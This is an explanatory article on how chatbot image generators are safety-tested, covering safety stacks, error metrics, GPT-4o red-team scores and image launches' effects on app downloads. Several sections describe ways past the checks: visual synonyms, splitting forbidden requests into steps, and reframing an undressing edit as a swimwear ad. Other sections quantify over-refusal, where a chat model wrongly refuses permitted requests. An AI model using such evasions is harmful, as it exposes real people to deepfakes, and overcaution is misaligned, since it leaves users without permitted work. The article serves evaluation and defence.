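# Safety evaluation of image generation in chatbots

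## How a chatbot makes a picture, and where it can be checked

Safety evaluation of image generation tests what pictures a chatbot will and will not make, before and after its release. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Grok (from xAI) all make pictures inside a conversation and edit photographs that users upload. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's models, up from about 3 billion reported two months earlier in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). At that volume, a fault that affected one image in a million would occur 4,000 times a week. No staff could look at that many pictures before users see them, so software does the checking.

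The software can fail by letting through a violative image (one that breaks the provider's content policy) or by refusing a request that the policy allows, which testers call over-refusal. Much of the public evidence on both failures comes from system cards, the reports in which a provider describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Google calls its reports model cards.

### Two ways to draw

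In tool-call generation, the older arrangement, the chat model writes a text prompt and sends it to a separate image model. ChatGPT worked this way from the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI added the image model DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, talked with the user and wrote the prompt, and OpenAI had tuned it to fill in detail where a request was vague. A user who asked for a portrait of a veterinarian got a more detailed scene than the one requested. DALL·E 3 received only the prompt, so it had no information from earlier messages except what GPT-4 included.

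The rewriting also served as a safeguard. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave unspecified people specific attributes. It also made mistakes, and sometimes added people to scenes where the user had asked for none.

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. Engineers train such a model by adding random noise to real pictures in small steps until nothing of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate, guided by the prompt, so all parts of the picture gradually become clear at the same time.

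Native image generation moves the drawing into the chat model itself, or into a model built into it, which can use the whole conversation and any uploaded pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network that takes in text, audio, images and video and puts out text, audio and images. The network is autoregressive: it produces a sequence one item at a time and predicts each item from everything before it. In symbols, the probability of a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

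p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The items are tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. *Beyond Next-Token* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional image token as "a quantized patch", a small square of the picture that the software replaces with the closest match in a fixed list. The user's messages and photographs are also tokens in the sequence, so they directly influence every patch the model draws. During training the network predicts from correct earlier tokens, but when it draws it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so errors build up. Ren and colleagues set out to reduce this known weakness.

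OpenAI made GPT-4o the default image generator in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Google had already opened native image generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers on 12 March (Kampf and Brichtova, *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*, 2025), and xAI had added an autoregressive image model, Aurora, to Grok in December 2024 (xAI, *Grok Image Generation Release*, 2024).

In practice the two designs overlap. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and then through diffusion to pixels. This hints that GPT-4o lays out an image in tokens and leaves the final rendering to a diffusion step, though the picture is a demonstration and not a technical specification. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image feature,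 describes the chat model still calling an image generation tool, much as GPT-4 did with DALL·E 3. Several of the safety checks happen at that handover.

### What the native design adds

The addendum names three abilities that set GPT-4o apart from DALL·E and ties them to new risks. The first is editing, in which the model takes one or more pictures and returns a changed version. A user can therefore start from a photograph of a real person, and OpenAI warned of alterations "detrimental to the people depicted". The old safeguard of deleting names from prompts does not protect that person, because a photograph identifies its subject without a name. Later models preserve likenesses better. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, the image model released in November 2025 blends up to 14 pictures and preserves the resemblance of up to five people.

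Photorealistic edits are riskier because viewers may mistake them for records of real events. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) names more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, as the model's main new danger.

The remaining ability in the addendum is following detailed instructions, which includes rendering readable text. OpenAI said GPT-4o could handle up to 10 to 20 distinct objects in a picture, compared with five to eight for other systems. A model that can label a bicycle's parts could also label a weapon's, and the addendum gives weapon schematics as its example. Pictures with readable text can also contain anything a written answer can, so a filter that checks only the chatbot's written answers will miss text in its pictures.

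Users can also refine a picture over many messages. OpenAI's demonstration begins with a photograph of a cat, adds a detective hat and a monocle, and ends several requests later with the menu screens of an imaginary video game about the cat. A user can get past a check that examines one message at a time by dividing a forbidden request into steps that each look harmless alone.

Chatbots next gained the ability to search the web and reason before drawing, Google's model in November 2025 and ChatGPT in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* treats the two as the same core capability, and adds that ChatGPT's version can make up to eight consistent images from one prompt. A user no longer has to supply the facts in an infographic, because the system can look them up. This is useful for recipes, but the system could also look up how to make a poison,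 which is why OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures from Images 2.0. Reasoning can also help with safety. OpenAI trained the thinking version to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture where it can.

### What the policies forbid

Providers sort harmful images into categories and test each one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists nine categories, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists six. The two sets have different boundaries, so the pairing below is approximate.

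| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro Image |
|---|---|
| Sexual | Sexually explicit content |
| Hate | Hate speech |
| Abuse | Harassment |
| Self-harm | Dangerous content, such as promoting suicide |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | Dangerous content, such as instructions for harmful acts |
| Violence and gore | no separate category |
| Extremism | no separate category |
| Political | no separate category |
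| Other, such as religious figures, compromising depictions of real people, and jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards) | no separate category |
| no separate category; OpenAI runs extra tests for risks around minors | Child sexual abuse material and exploitation |
| no separate category | Medical advice against scientific or medical consensus |

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to make or possess in most countries. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, whether real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Neither list has a separate row for it. In OpenAI's scheme, such a picture could fall under "sexual", "abuse" or "other", so the category scores don't measure how often a model produces it.

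### Two requests and the checks they meet

In an invented example, one user asks a chatbot for a watercolour of a lighthouse with the words "Happy 70th, Gran". Another uploads a photograph of a woman he does not know, copied from her public profile, and asks the chatbot to show her undressed. Both requests go through the safety stack, the full set of checks on a request and its image. This section presents the checks in the order given in OpenAI's descriptions from 2025 and 2026.

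The chat model reads the request first. Its training lets it decline to start image generation, which OpenAI calls the first line of defence. The model accepts the lighthouse request. It refuses the second user's request, so he tries again and describes the job as a swimwear advertisement. Suppose the chat model accepts this.

The prompt layer comes next, and it checks the request before an image exists. Classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, look for requests that break the policy. In the Images 2.5 version, language models do this. Stopping a request at this layer saves the computation needed to generate an image, but the check covers only the description, not the image itself. Testers of early DALL·E 3 got round it with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for "blood". The second request passes this layer because a swimwear advertisement is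 not forbidden.

The image layer checks both uploaded and finished pictures. For GPT-4o, OpenAI compared every upload with known CSAM, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It reported confirmed matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, and banned the accounts. Another classifier sorted uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person, and at launch the system refused to edit any realistic photograph of a child. The woman is an adult and her photograph is ordinary, so neither check would block it.

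When a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks the chatbot to undress her gradually, the user's intent is clear only from the photograph and the prompt together. OpenAI lists combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts as one of Images 2.5's protections against malicious edits. If that check also misses the request, the model generates the image.

A safety reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI trained this multimodal model, which handles both text and images, to judge whether a request or picture breaks the company's policy. If the model flags either one, the user sees no picture. The lighthouse picture passes, and the system attaches provenance data, which is evidence of where the image came from.

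The last stage is account review, after the conversation. OpenAI describes this in some detail for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns and the company suspends some offending accounts. For the other categories, it mentions only "broader offline and online monitoring and enforcement". It is therefore unclear whether the second user would lose his account after several blocked attempts.

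Because any one check can stop a request, adding a check can only lower the number of violative images that users see and can only raise the number of wrongful refusals. An added check prevents more violative images when its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. In the Images 2.0 stack, the same safety reasoning model inspects both the input and the finished picture, so a blind spot in that model would weaken both inspections.

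### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts, half asking for things the policy forbids and half for things it allows. The tester lets the model draw all 1,000 pictures and records which ones the checks would have stopped. A grader model then labels each picture as violating the policy or not.

| Prompts | Pictures | Number | Stopped | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 forbidden | violative | 200 | 180 | 20 |
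| | harmless | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| 500 allowed | harmless | 500 | 40 | 460 |

Recall is the share of items that should be caught that the checks do catch. They stopped 180 of 200 violative pictures, so recall is 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. The checks stopped 240 pictures, and 180 of them were violative, so precision is 75%. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed prompts that were refused, here 40 of 500, or 8%. The unsafe-shown rate is the share of all test prompts that end with a violative image reaching the user, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

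Each of these figures depends on what the tester counts. Twenty of the wrongly stopped pictures came from forbidden prompts for which the model drew something harmless. If the tester judges the request instead of the picture, those stops were right, and precision rises to 83%. If the tester had used only the 500 forbidden prompts, the unsafe-shown rate would be 4% with the same model and checks. One of the two main safety figures can also get worse while the other improves. If a safer model drew only 50 violative pictures and the checks caught 40 of them, recall would drop from 90% to 80%, but the unsafe-shown rate would halve to 1%.

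Testers also report recall for each layer. If the prompt layer alone would have caught 120 of the 200 violative pictures and the image layer alone 165, the combined recall is still 180 out of 200, because both layers catch many of the same pictures. The prompt layer therefore adds 15 pictures that the image layer missed.

OpenAI has changed the metrics it reports from card to card. In 2025 it reported two scores, "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", where higher is better. In April 2026 it reported "safe output", the share of images that the grader passed or the checks caught. Subtracting this from 100% gives the unsafe-shown rate per image generated. By September 2026 OpenAI reported the unsafe-shown rate directly, as "Unsafe Generation Presented".

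All of these depend on the grader. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had the grader judge each picture ten times and took the consensus. This reduces random errors but does not correct a misreading of the policy that the grader repeats every time. The prompts matter just as much. OpenAI wrote the prompts in its 2026 tests to provoke violations, and says the results do not show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

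### Why a picture is harder to judge than a sentence

An image is often harder to predict from the request than a text answer, because the model adds many details the user didn't ask for. Checking the prompt therefore can't catch some problem images. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced a suggestive image when asked for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, and OpenAI found this tendency strongest in pictures of women. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, some of whom the user had not named.

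When a classifier flagged a finished picture as racy, OpenAI's remedy was to run the prompt again and use a classifier to steer the diffusion process away from such images. On prompts that OpenAI had designed to provoke unintended racy pictures, the released version produced them 0.7% of the time.

An unsafe prompt can also produce a harmless picture, and this spoiled OpenAI's first attempt to train its classifier for racy images. The company had labelled training pictures as safe or unsafe by their prompts, so the labels were often wrong. Cleaning them helped, but the classifier still had trouble with pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI made training examples of this kind by pasting racy images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless ones, so that the classifier could not rely on signs of pasting.

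The effect showed in a test on 64 hard pictures, many with only a small offensive area. OpenAI's first classifier caught one of them. Better settings and cleaner labels raised the number to 31, and adding the pasted examples raised it to 41. When the classifier looked at three overlapping crops of each picture instead of only the centre, it caught 50. Over the same changes, false alarms on a separate test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. The test is small, but a rise from one to 50 is too large to put down to chance.

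Better classifiers do not help when the decision depends on facts that the picture does not show. A nude image of an adult can look the same whether or not that person consented to it. Software also cannot tell from a photograph whether the person who uploaded it is the person in it. Providers therefore use general rules. For example, OpenAI applies stricter limits on nudity and graphic violence whenever a real person's image is part of the conversation, whether or not that person would object.

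OpenAI tried to block all pictures of public figures in DALL·E. With GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures, partly to permit satire and political speech, and let those who objected opt out. Harassment of private people is harder to write a rule for, because a picture of a particular dog or front door may be a threat that only one person would recognize, and a safety reasoning model would miss it as other people would. OpenAI acknowledges that some bullying "would only be apparent to the intended recipient" and directs people to its help centre, where they can report a picture only after it has been made.

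## What image launches did for the user numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini

Providers take on the cost and risk of image generation partly because it is popular. *Image generation features supercharge AI app downloads*, by the market research firm EMARKETER, calls it "both a user acquisition driver and a retention tool". The figures behind this claim count app downloads, so they support the point about acquisition but not the one about retention.

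Downloads, active users, time spent and revenue are easy to confuse. A download is one installation of an app, whether or not the person opens it again. Active users are people who use a service in a given day, week or month. Time spent is how long they use it, which xAI has tracked as "user active seconds". Revenue is what they pay. Retention, the share of new users still active after a set period, connects downloads to active users. If the new users leave, an app can gain millions of downloads and have no more active users three months later than before.

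### Downloads

The main evidence on downloads comes from Appfigures, a company that estimates app-store downloads and spending. In April 2026 Nelson, in *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, used its data to compare image and video launches with releases of new language models. For each launch he took the app's estimated downloads over the next 28 days and subtracted its baseline, the level before the launch:

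added downloads = downloads in the 28 days after launch − downloads expected at the pre-launch rate

He estimated added spending in the same way.

| Launch | Kind | Added downloads | Added spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | language model | 28 million | not given |
| GPT-4o images in ChatGPT, March 2025 | image model | 12 million | $70 million |
| Nano Banana in Gemini, August 2025 | image model | 22 million | $181,000 |
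| Vibes in Meta AI, September 2025 | feed of AI-generated videos | 2.6 million | no meaningful revenue |

Nelson found that image and video launches added 6.5 times as many downloads as ordinary model releases, excluding DeepSeek. For ChatGPT alone, images added about 4.5 times as many as the average of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which puts that average at roughly 2.7 million. PetaPixel's *Images, Not Chatbots, Drive Downloads for AI Apps* wrongly gives the 4.5 as a multiple of ChatGPT's normal downloads. The real rise was much smaller, since the 12 million downloads that images added are less than 4% of the 318 million ChatGPT's app had in the part of 2025 covered by Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*.

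Gemini's downloads rose more than ChatGPT's, both in absolute numbers and relative to its size. They more than quadrupled, with an extra 22 million over 28 days. If they exactly quadrupled, Gemini would ordinarily have about 7 million downloads in 28 days.

Nelson excluded DeepSeek because he thinks worldwide news coverage of a little-known company caused its surge, which would make it a poor guide to the usual effect of a new language model. That is reasonable, but the image launches were also news. Including DeepSeek's 28 million with the three ChatGPT language models raises the average from 2.7 million to 9 million, and the figure for GPT-4o's images falls from 4.5 times the average to 1.3 times. PetaPixel credits the surge partly to Janus-Pro-7B, an image model that DeepSeek also released, but the coverage Nelson describes was about whether the company could challenge OpenAI and Anthropic.

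### The companies' own counts

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week of GPT-4o's image feature, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. Those people included existing users. Orosz (2025) interviewed two of OpenAI's engineering leaders for *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* and reported 100 million new sign-ups in that week. At the peak, on 31 March, a million people joined in an hour. In 2022, ChatGPT had needed five days to reach its first million users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Fortune (2025).

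The 100 million sign-ups are not directly comparable with Appfigures' 12 million added downloads. Sign-ups include people who would have joined anyway and people who used the website instead of the app, and one person can open several accounts. The sign-up total is also surprisingly high, at an average of almost 600,000 an hour for a week.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024, two years after its launch, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. If everyone who signed up in that one week had stayed, they would account for more than a quarter of the growth over those eight months.

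Google's figures for Nano Banana are lower. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026), a study by Google staff, reported 10 million new Gemini users and more than 200 million images within a week of the launch. By May 2026 the total had passed 50 billion images, an average of well over a billion a week.

OpenAI reported still larger counts of 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion in November, but these are a poor guide to how many people use ChatGPT. Both counts include images made through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and the November count also includes images made with Codex, its coding tool. A shop can add 10,000 product photographs to the total through the API without anyone opening ChatGPT. Within ChatGPT, a single user who asks for eight versions of a picture adds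 eight images.

The same caution applies to national totals. According to Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026), Altman said users in India made more than a billion images with Images 2.0 in less than a month after its release in April 2026.

### Revenue

Gemini gained almost twice as many downloads as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT accounted for nearly all the added spending. Added spending per added download was about $5.80 for ChatGPT and less than one cent for Gemini. This spending did not necessarily come from new users, because existing users could also subscribe.

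The delay in giving free users the feature probably contributed, since anyone who wanted a picture immediately had a reason to pay. OpenAI had planned to release it to paying subscribers first and to free users later the same day, but Orosz reports that heavy demand delayed the free release until 27 March, two days after launch, and that OpenAI then extended it gradually.

According to Mathrubhumi, India had 13.7% of ChatGPT's lifetime installations and the United States 10.3%, but Americans provided over 38% of the revenue. A trend that spreads mainly in India therefore raises downloads much more than revenue. India has since become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's managing director there still finds it hard to turn users into paying subscribers.

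Part of the gap may come from where people pay. Appfigures estimates what people spend in an app through the app stores, but Google sells Gemini's paid plans as part of Google One, a subscription that also covers storage, and both companies take payments on the web. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, puts the yearly growth in paid subscriptions at nearly 300% for Gemini and 155% for ChatGPT. Gemini's faster growth doesn't mean it earned more, because it started from a smaller base, but it is hard to reconcile with the impression that almost nobody paid for Gemini.

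Higher spending also does not necessarily bring higher profit, because generating pictures and videos takes a lot of computing power. EMARKETER reports that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was costing the company $1 million a day in April 2026, and that OpenAI had announced it would discontinue the model.

### Whether people stayed

ChatGPT's downloads rose 11% in a week with the release of Images 2.0, while daily active users and sessions (separate visits to the app) each rose only about 1%. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a hit in India*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, attributes these estimates to the research firm Sensor Tower. Since users and sessions grew by about the same proportion, the average user opened the app about as often as before.

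However, the newcomers may have stayed even though daily users rose only slightly, because one week of extra downloads adds little to a large app's daily total. Suppose an app has 300 million daily users and 10 million downloads a week. An 11% increase in downloads would bring 1.1 million extra installations. Even if all of those people used the app every day, daily users would rise by less than 0.4%.

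Gemini had fewer users than ChatGPT, so an effect would be easier to see. Sensor Tower found that Gemini's monthly users grew 30% between August and November 2025, about five times ChatGPT's rate, and that time spent in the app also rose (*Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants). This is the best public evidence that Nano Banana had a lasting effect, because people who tried it once in September and left would not count as users in November.

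Even so, images were not the only change, as Google also released its Gemini 3 language model in November. Moore and Moore call image models a big driver of Gemini's growth, but they also reported in mid-December that its growth rate on desktop had increased in each of the previous five months. The increases began around July or August, and Nano Banana came out only in late August, so something else may already have been attracting users.

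Moore and Moore also give retention estimates from the data firm Yipit. Half of ChatGPT's desktop users were still active in their twelfth month, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. Among paying users, the figures were 68% for ChatGPT and 57% for Gemini. On an average day, 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it, compared with 21% for Gemini. The twelve-month figures don't show whether people who joined for the image features stayed, because anyone who had reached a twelfth month by December 2025 had joined by about the end of 2024, before either image launch.

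Sora's app shows that a visual product can attract people and then lose them. It had more than 12 million downloads, but Sensor Tower estimated that fewer than 8% of users were still active after 30 days, compared with over 30% for the top consumer apps. But Sora was a separate app for making and sharing videos, whereas people who come to a chatbot for a portrait may keep using it for other tasks, such as homework.

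### What people do with the feature

Message data show use over a longer period. Chatterji and colleagues, several of them OpenAI staff, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read them. The sample excluded users who were under 18, were not logged in or had opted out of having their messages used for training.

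The share of messages in the "multimedia" category rose from 2% to just over 7% in about a year. It jumped in April 2025, after the image launch, then fell back but stayed well above its old level, so people clearly kept using the feature after the initial excitement. Total messages also grew, from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rise from about 9 million multimedia messages a day to about 180 million.

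The multimedia category is broader than image generation, because it also covers requests to analyse a picture and to create or find other media. Its share of messages has changed little since mid-2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia was the fastest-growing use and reached 7.8% of messages after the release of Images 2.0, with over 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The report describes a steady rise during 2026, so the share had probably dipped after mid-2025.

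None of this shows whether images made people use ChatGPT more overall. Someone who sends ten messages about a birthday card may be sending them instead of other messages or in addition to them. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew among users from every sign-up period, which they attribute to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses. OpenAI's newer *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That analysis excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and it did not separate users who made images from those who didn't. OpenAI's public dataset, described in *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026, but it reports only each topic's share of messages, so it cannot show whether a particular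 user came back.

People's reasons for making pictures may help predict whether they will return. Tucker-Ray and colleagues studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026, with 5.2 million prompts. They used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide what any one conversation contained. Their software grouped similar conversations into clusters and described each cluster. Of the 831 clusters they kept, 375 matched social media trends, such as turning photographs into cartoons or oil paintings. The other 456 were for practical uses, including logos, product photographs, floor plans and chemistry diagrams.

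A restaurant that changes its menu every month has a reason to keep generating images, while someone who has already made a cartoon portrait may not. But the clusters do not show how common each use is, because they differ in size and the researchers kept only the recreational clusters that matched known trends. Nearly 80% of the conversations in the viral group involved people. The trends that attract new users therefore also bring many requests involving human likenesses, which are among the hardest for the safety checks to judge.

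### Why the launches are hard to compare

The surge in March 2025 followed a craze among users for turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. In India, the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar joined in, and Ghibli-style pictures of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, circulated. OpenAI's engineers told Orosz that they had planned for only about as much growth as the DALL·E 3 launch had brought, and the head of ChatGPT engineering called the result "orders of magnitude larger" than earlier launches. Together with the modest response to Images 2.0, this suggests that a new image model does not reliably produce a surge. The launches that Nelson singles out include the most famous successes, so their average probably overstates the effect of a typical image launch.

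Price may also explain some of the 4.5-fold difference. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to paying users, which gave other people little reason to install the app, whereas GPT-4o's image generation became free within days.

A flat baseline also overstates a launch's effect when an app is already growing. Mathrubhumi reports that ChatGPT's 2025 downloads were 2.8 times those of the same period a year earlier. Spread evenly over a year, that is growth of about 8% every 28 days without any launch. For an app with 30 million downloads in the 28 days before a launch, a flat baseline would credit the launch with about 2.4 million downloads that would have happened anyway. That is a fifth of the 12 million for images, but nearly as large as the 2.7 million average for the language models. Correcting for it would therefore make the image launch look even stronger relative to the language models. Nelson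 does not explain how he set the baseline, so he may already have allowed for growth.

The windows for two launches can also overlap. Orosz dates GPT-4.5 to 5 March 2025, 20 days before GPT-4o's image generation, so the last week of GPT-4.5's 28-day window would include the start of the image craze. Unless Nelson corrected for this, some downloads due to image generation would count towards GPT-4.5.

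Appfigures, Sensor Tower and Yipit all sell estimates of app use, and only the companies that run the apps have exact records. An estimate that is 20% too high would not change the finding that a surge followed Nano Banana's launch, but an error of that size could easily hide a real difference of a few percent in retention or create a false one.

### A test that would settle it

OpenAI's staggered release in March 2025 could not serve as an experiment. Paying subscribers, who got image generation first, were already more committed than free users, who waited only two days for it.

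A better test would assign people at random. OpenAI or Google could take a million new accounts, give half of them image generation immediately and make the other half wait 90 days. News coverage and viral trends would reach both groups, so they could not explain a difference between them. The effect on retention would be

share of the image group still active − share of the waiting group still active,

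measured after 30 days and again just before the waiting group gets the feature. If about a quarter of users normally stay for 30 days, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.2 percentage points between groups of this size. Even an effect of half a point would be clear. The company could compare time spent and subscriptions in the same way.

Some people in the waiting group would have joined only to make pictures, and they might leave because they could not. That would make images seem better at keeping users than they are. Testing the feature on existing users would reduce this bias, but it would not measure how many newcomers stay.

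Measuring the effect on downloads requires a different design, because a company cannot assign people to groups before they install the app. It could instead release the feature first in randomly chosen regions and compare downloads there with downloads in regions without it. This comparison would tend to understate the effect, because pictures shared online would also lead people in the other regions to download the app.

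In either design, the company should also count messages unrelated to images. If these increased in the group with image generation, the feature would be leading people to use the rest of the chatbot more. If they fell by as much as image requests rose, people would only be replacing other uses with image requests.

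## GPT-4o image generation, March 2025: unsafe images against wrongful refusals

OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-4o's image feature on launch day, in the addendum to the GPT-4o system card. The company measured violative images and over-refusal on the same prompts, with and without the chat model's own refusals. Its later system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no over-refusal figure.

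The two scores, not_unsafe and not_overrefuse, range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Neither is very informative without the other, because a system that refused every request would score 1 on not_unsafe, and a system that drew everything would score 1 on not_overrefuse.

### Three test sets

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system produce what it should not. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used vetted outsiders from its Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing. OpenAI gave the testers topics to explore and let them devise jailbreaks. It then built an automated test from thousands of their conversations, which it reran through the safety stack.

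Replaying recorded conversations makes the test repeatable but weakens the attack. A person can reword a refused request, but the recorded messages are fixed, and the tester wrote them in reply to an earlier version of the system. The scores may therefore overstate how well the system resists a determined user.

OpenAI also used its written policies to generate thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded pictures. This let it test each part of the policies more thoroughly than human testers could. However, these conversations may resemble the policies' wording more closely than real requests do.

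The remaining set consists of text prompts that OpenAI chose from different safety categories to match what it expected users to send to the live product. OpenAI does not say how many it used. Because the prompts are text only, they do not test the editing of uploaded photographs, one of the main new risks.

OpenAI ran each set twice, once with only the prompt and image checks able to block an image and once with the chat model also able to refuse. The arrows show how the results changed when the chat model could refuse.

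| Test set | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Real-world prompts | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

OpenAI took the similar results on the red-team and synthetic sets as further evidence that its policies worked consistently. The similarity suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of prompts, but a mistake in how OpenAI graded the images could affect both sets equally.

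### The cost of the chat model's refusals

On the red-team set, a not_unsafe score of 0.955 means 45 unsafe images per 1,000 prompts. The chat model's refusals cut that to 29 but raised wrongful refusals from 59 to 144 over the same 1,000 prompts. That is 16 fewer unsafe images and 85 more wrongful refusals, or about five for each unsafe image prevented.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI computed both scores over all prompts, which the addendum does not confirm. OpenAI may have computed not_overrefuse from allowed requests only and not_unsafe from forbidden requests only. The addendum also does not give the mix of allowed and forbidden requests, which heavily affects the result.

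| Assumption about 1,000 red-team prompts | Unsafe images avoided | Extra allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores cover all 1,000 | 16 | 85 |
| not_unsafe covers all 1,000; not_overrefuse covers 500 allowed prompts | 16 | about 43 |
| not_unsafe covers 500 forbidden prompts; not_overrefuse covers 500 allowed ones | 8 | about 43 |
| not_unsafe covers 900 forbidden prompts; not_overrefuse covers 100 allowed ones | about 14 | about 9 |

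Under the last assumption, the chat model prevents unsafe images more often than it wrongly refuses requests. That mix of prompts is plausible, since red teamers mostly ask for disallowed images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later defined not_unsafe as a check that the model "did not produce output that is disallowed". A grader can apply that check to any prompt, so the more natural reading is that not_unsafe averages over all prompts. The definition does not show how OpenAI calculated not_overrefuse.

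If both scores cover all prompts, the chat model prevented 6 unsafe images per 1,000 borderline requests in the synthetic conversations, but wrongly refused 69 more requests. On the real-world prompts, which were meant to represent everyday use, it prevented 3 per 1,000 and wrongly refused 3 more. Its caution therefore led to more wrongful refusals per unsafe image prevented on the synthetic conversations. However, a difference of 3 in 1,000 could easily be chance if the real-world set was small.

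Whether preventing one unsafe image justifies five wrongful refusals depends on the image. A sexual deepfake and an overly gory cartoon each count as one violation, although the deepfake does far more harm. A wrongful refusal can also leave someone without a birthday card or a teaching aid. OpenAI could apply stricter checks only to the worst categories, and the results by type of content are more useful for that decision than the overall scores.

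### Results by type of content

OpenAI uses an automated grader to judge the results and gives separate scores for three groups of content. The arrows again show the effect of adding the chat model's refusals.

| Content | Test set | Examples | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic | Red teamers | 364 | 0.971 → 0.979 | 0.912 → 0.884 |
| Erotic | Synthetic | 927 | 0.990 → 0.992 | 0.875 → 0.859 |
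| Violent, abusive or hateful | Red teamers | 1,266 | 0.914 → 0.952 | 0.917 → 0.795 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Synthetic | 1,627 | 0.959 → 0.968 | 0.889 → 0.821 |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Red teamers | 25 | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.959 → 0.959 |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Synthetic | 309 | 0.972 → 0.977 | 0.974 → 0.948 |

Violent, abusive and hateful images were the most difficult category. On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model reduced violative images from 86 to 48 per 1,000, the largest improvement in the table, but wrongful refusals rose from 83 to 205 per 1,000. The rules for this category depend on context. For example, a swastika may be acceptable in a history lesson but forbidden on a recruitment poster. A chat model that cannot tell the two apart can avoid drawing the poster by refusing both requests, but it then wrongly refuses the history lesson.

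For erotic content, the chat model added little protection because the other checks already stopped most violations. It prevented 8 more violative images per 1,000 on the red teamers' prompts and 2 on the synthetic ones.

The three red-team groups contain 1,655 examples, and their combined not_unsafe score without chat refusals is about 0.93, lower than the overall 0.955. If the groups do not overlap and the scores are simple averages, the full set must include at least about 900 other conversations with better results. OpenAI does not say what those conversations were about, and it gives no separate score for pictures of public figures, where it had relaxed its rules most visibly.

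### Two odd results

The lowest not_unsafe scores overall are for the real-world prompts, even though the red teamers were the ones trying to defeat the system. Even with the chat model's refusals, 68 of every 1,000 real-world prompts led to a violative image, compared with 29 of every 1,000 red teamers' prompts.

The set is very unlikely to be a fair sample of ordinary requests. If it were, about 48 million of the 700 million images that users made in the first week would have broken OpenAI's policy. The examples come from safety categories, so they probably include far more sensitive requests than normal traffic does.

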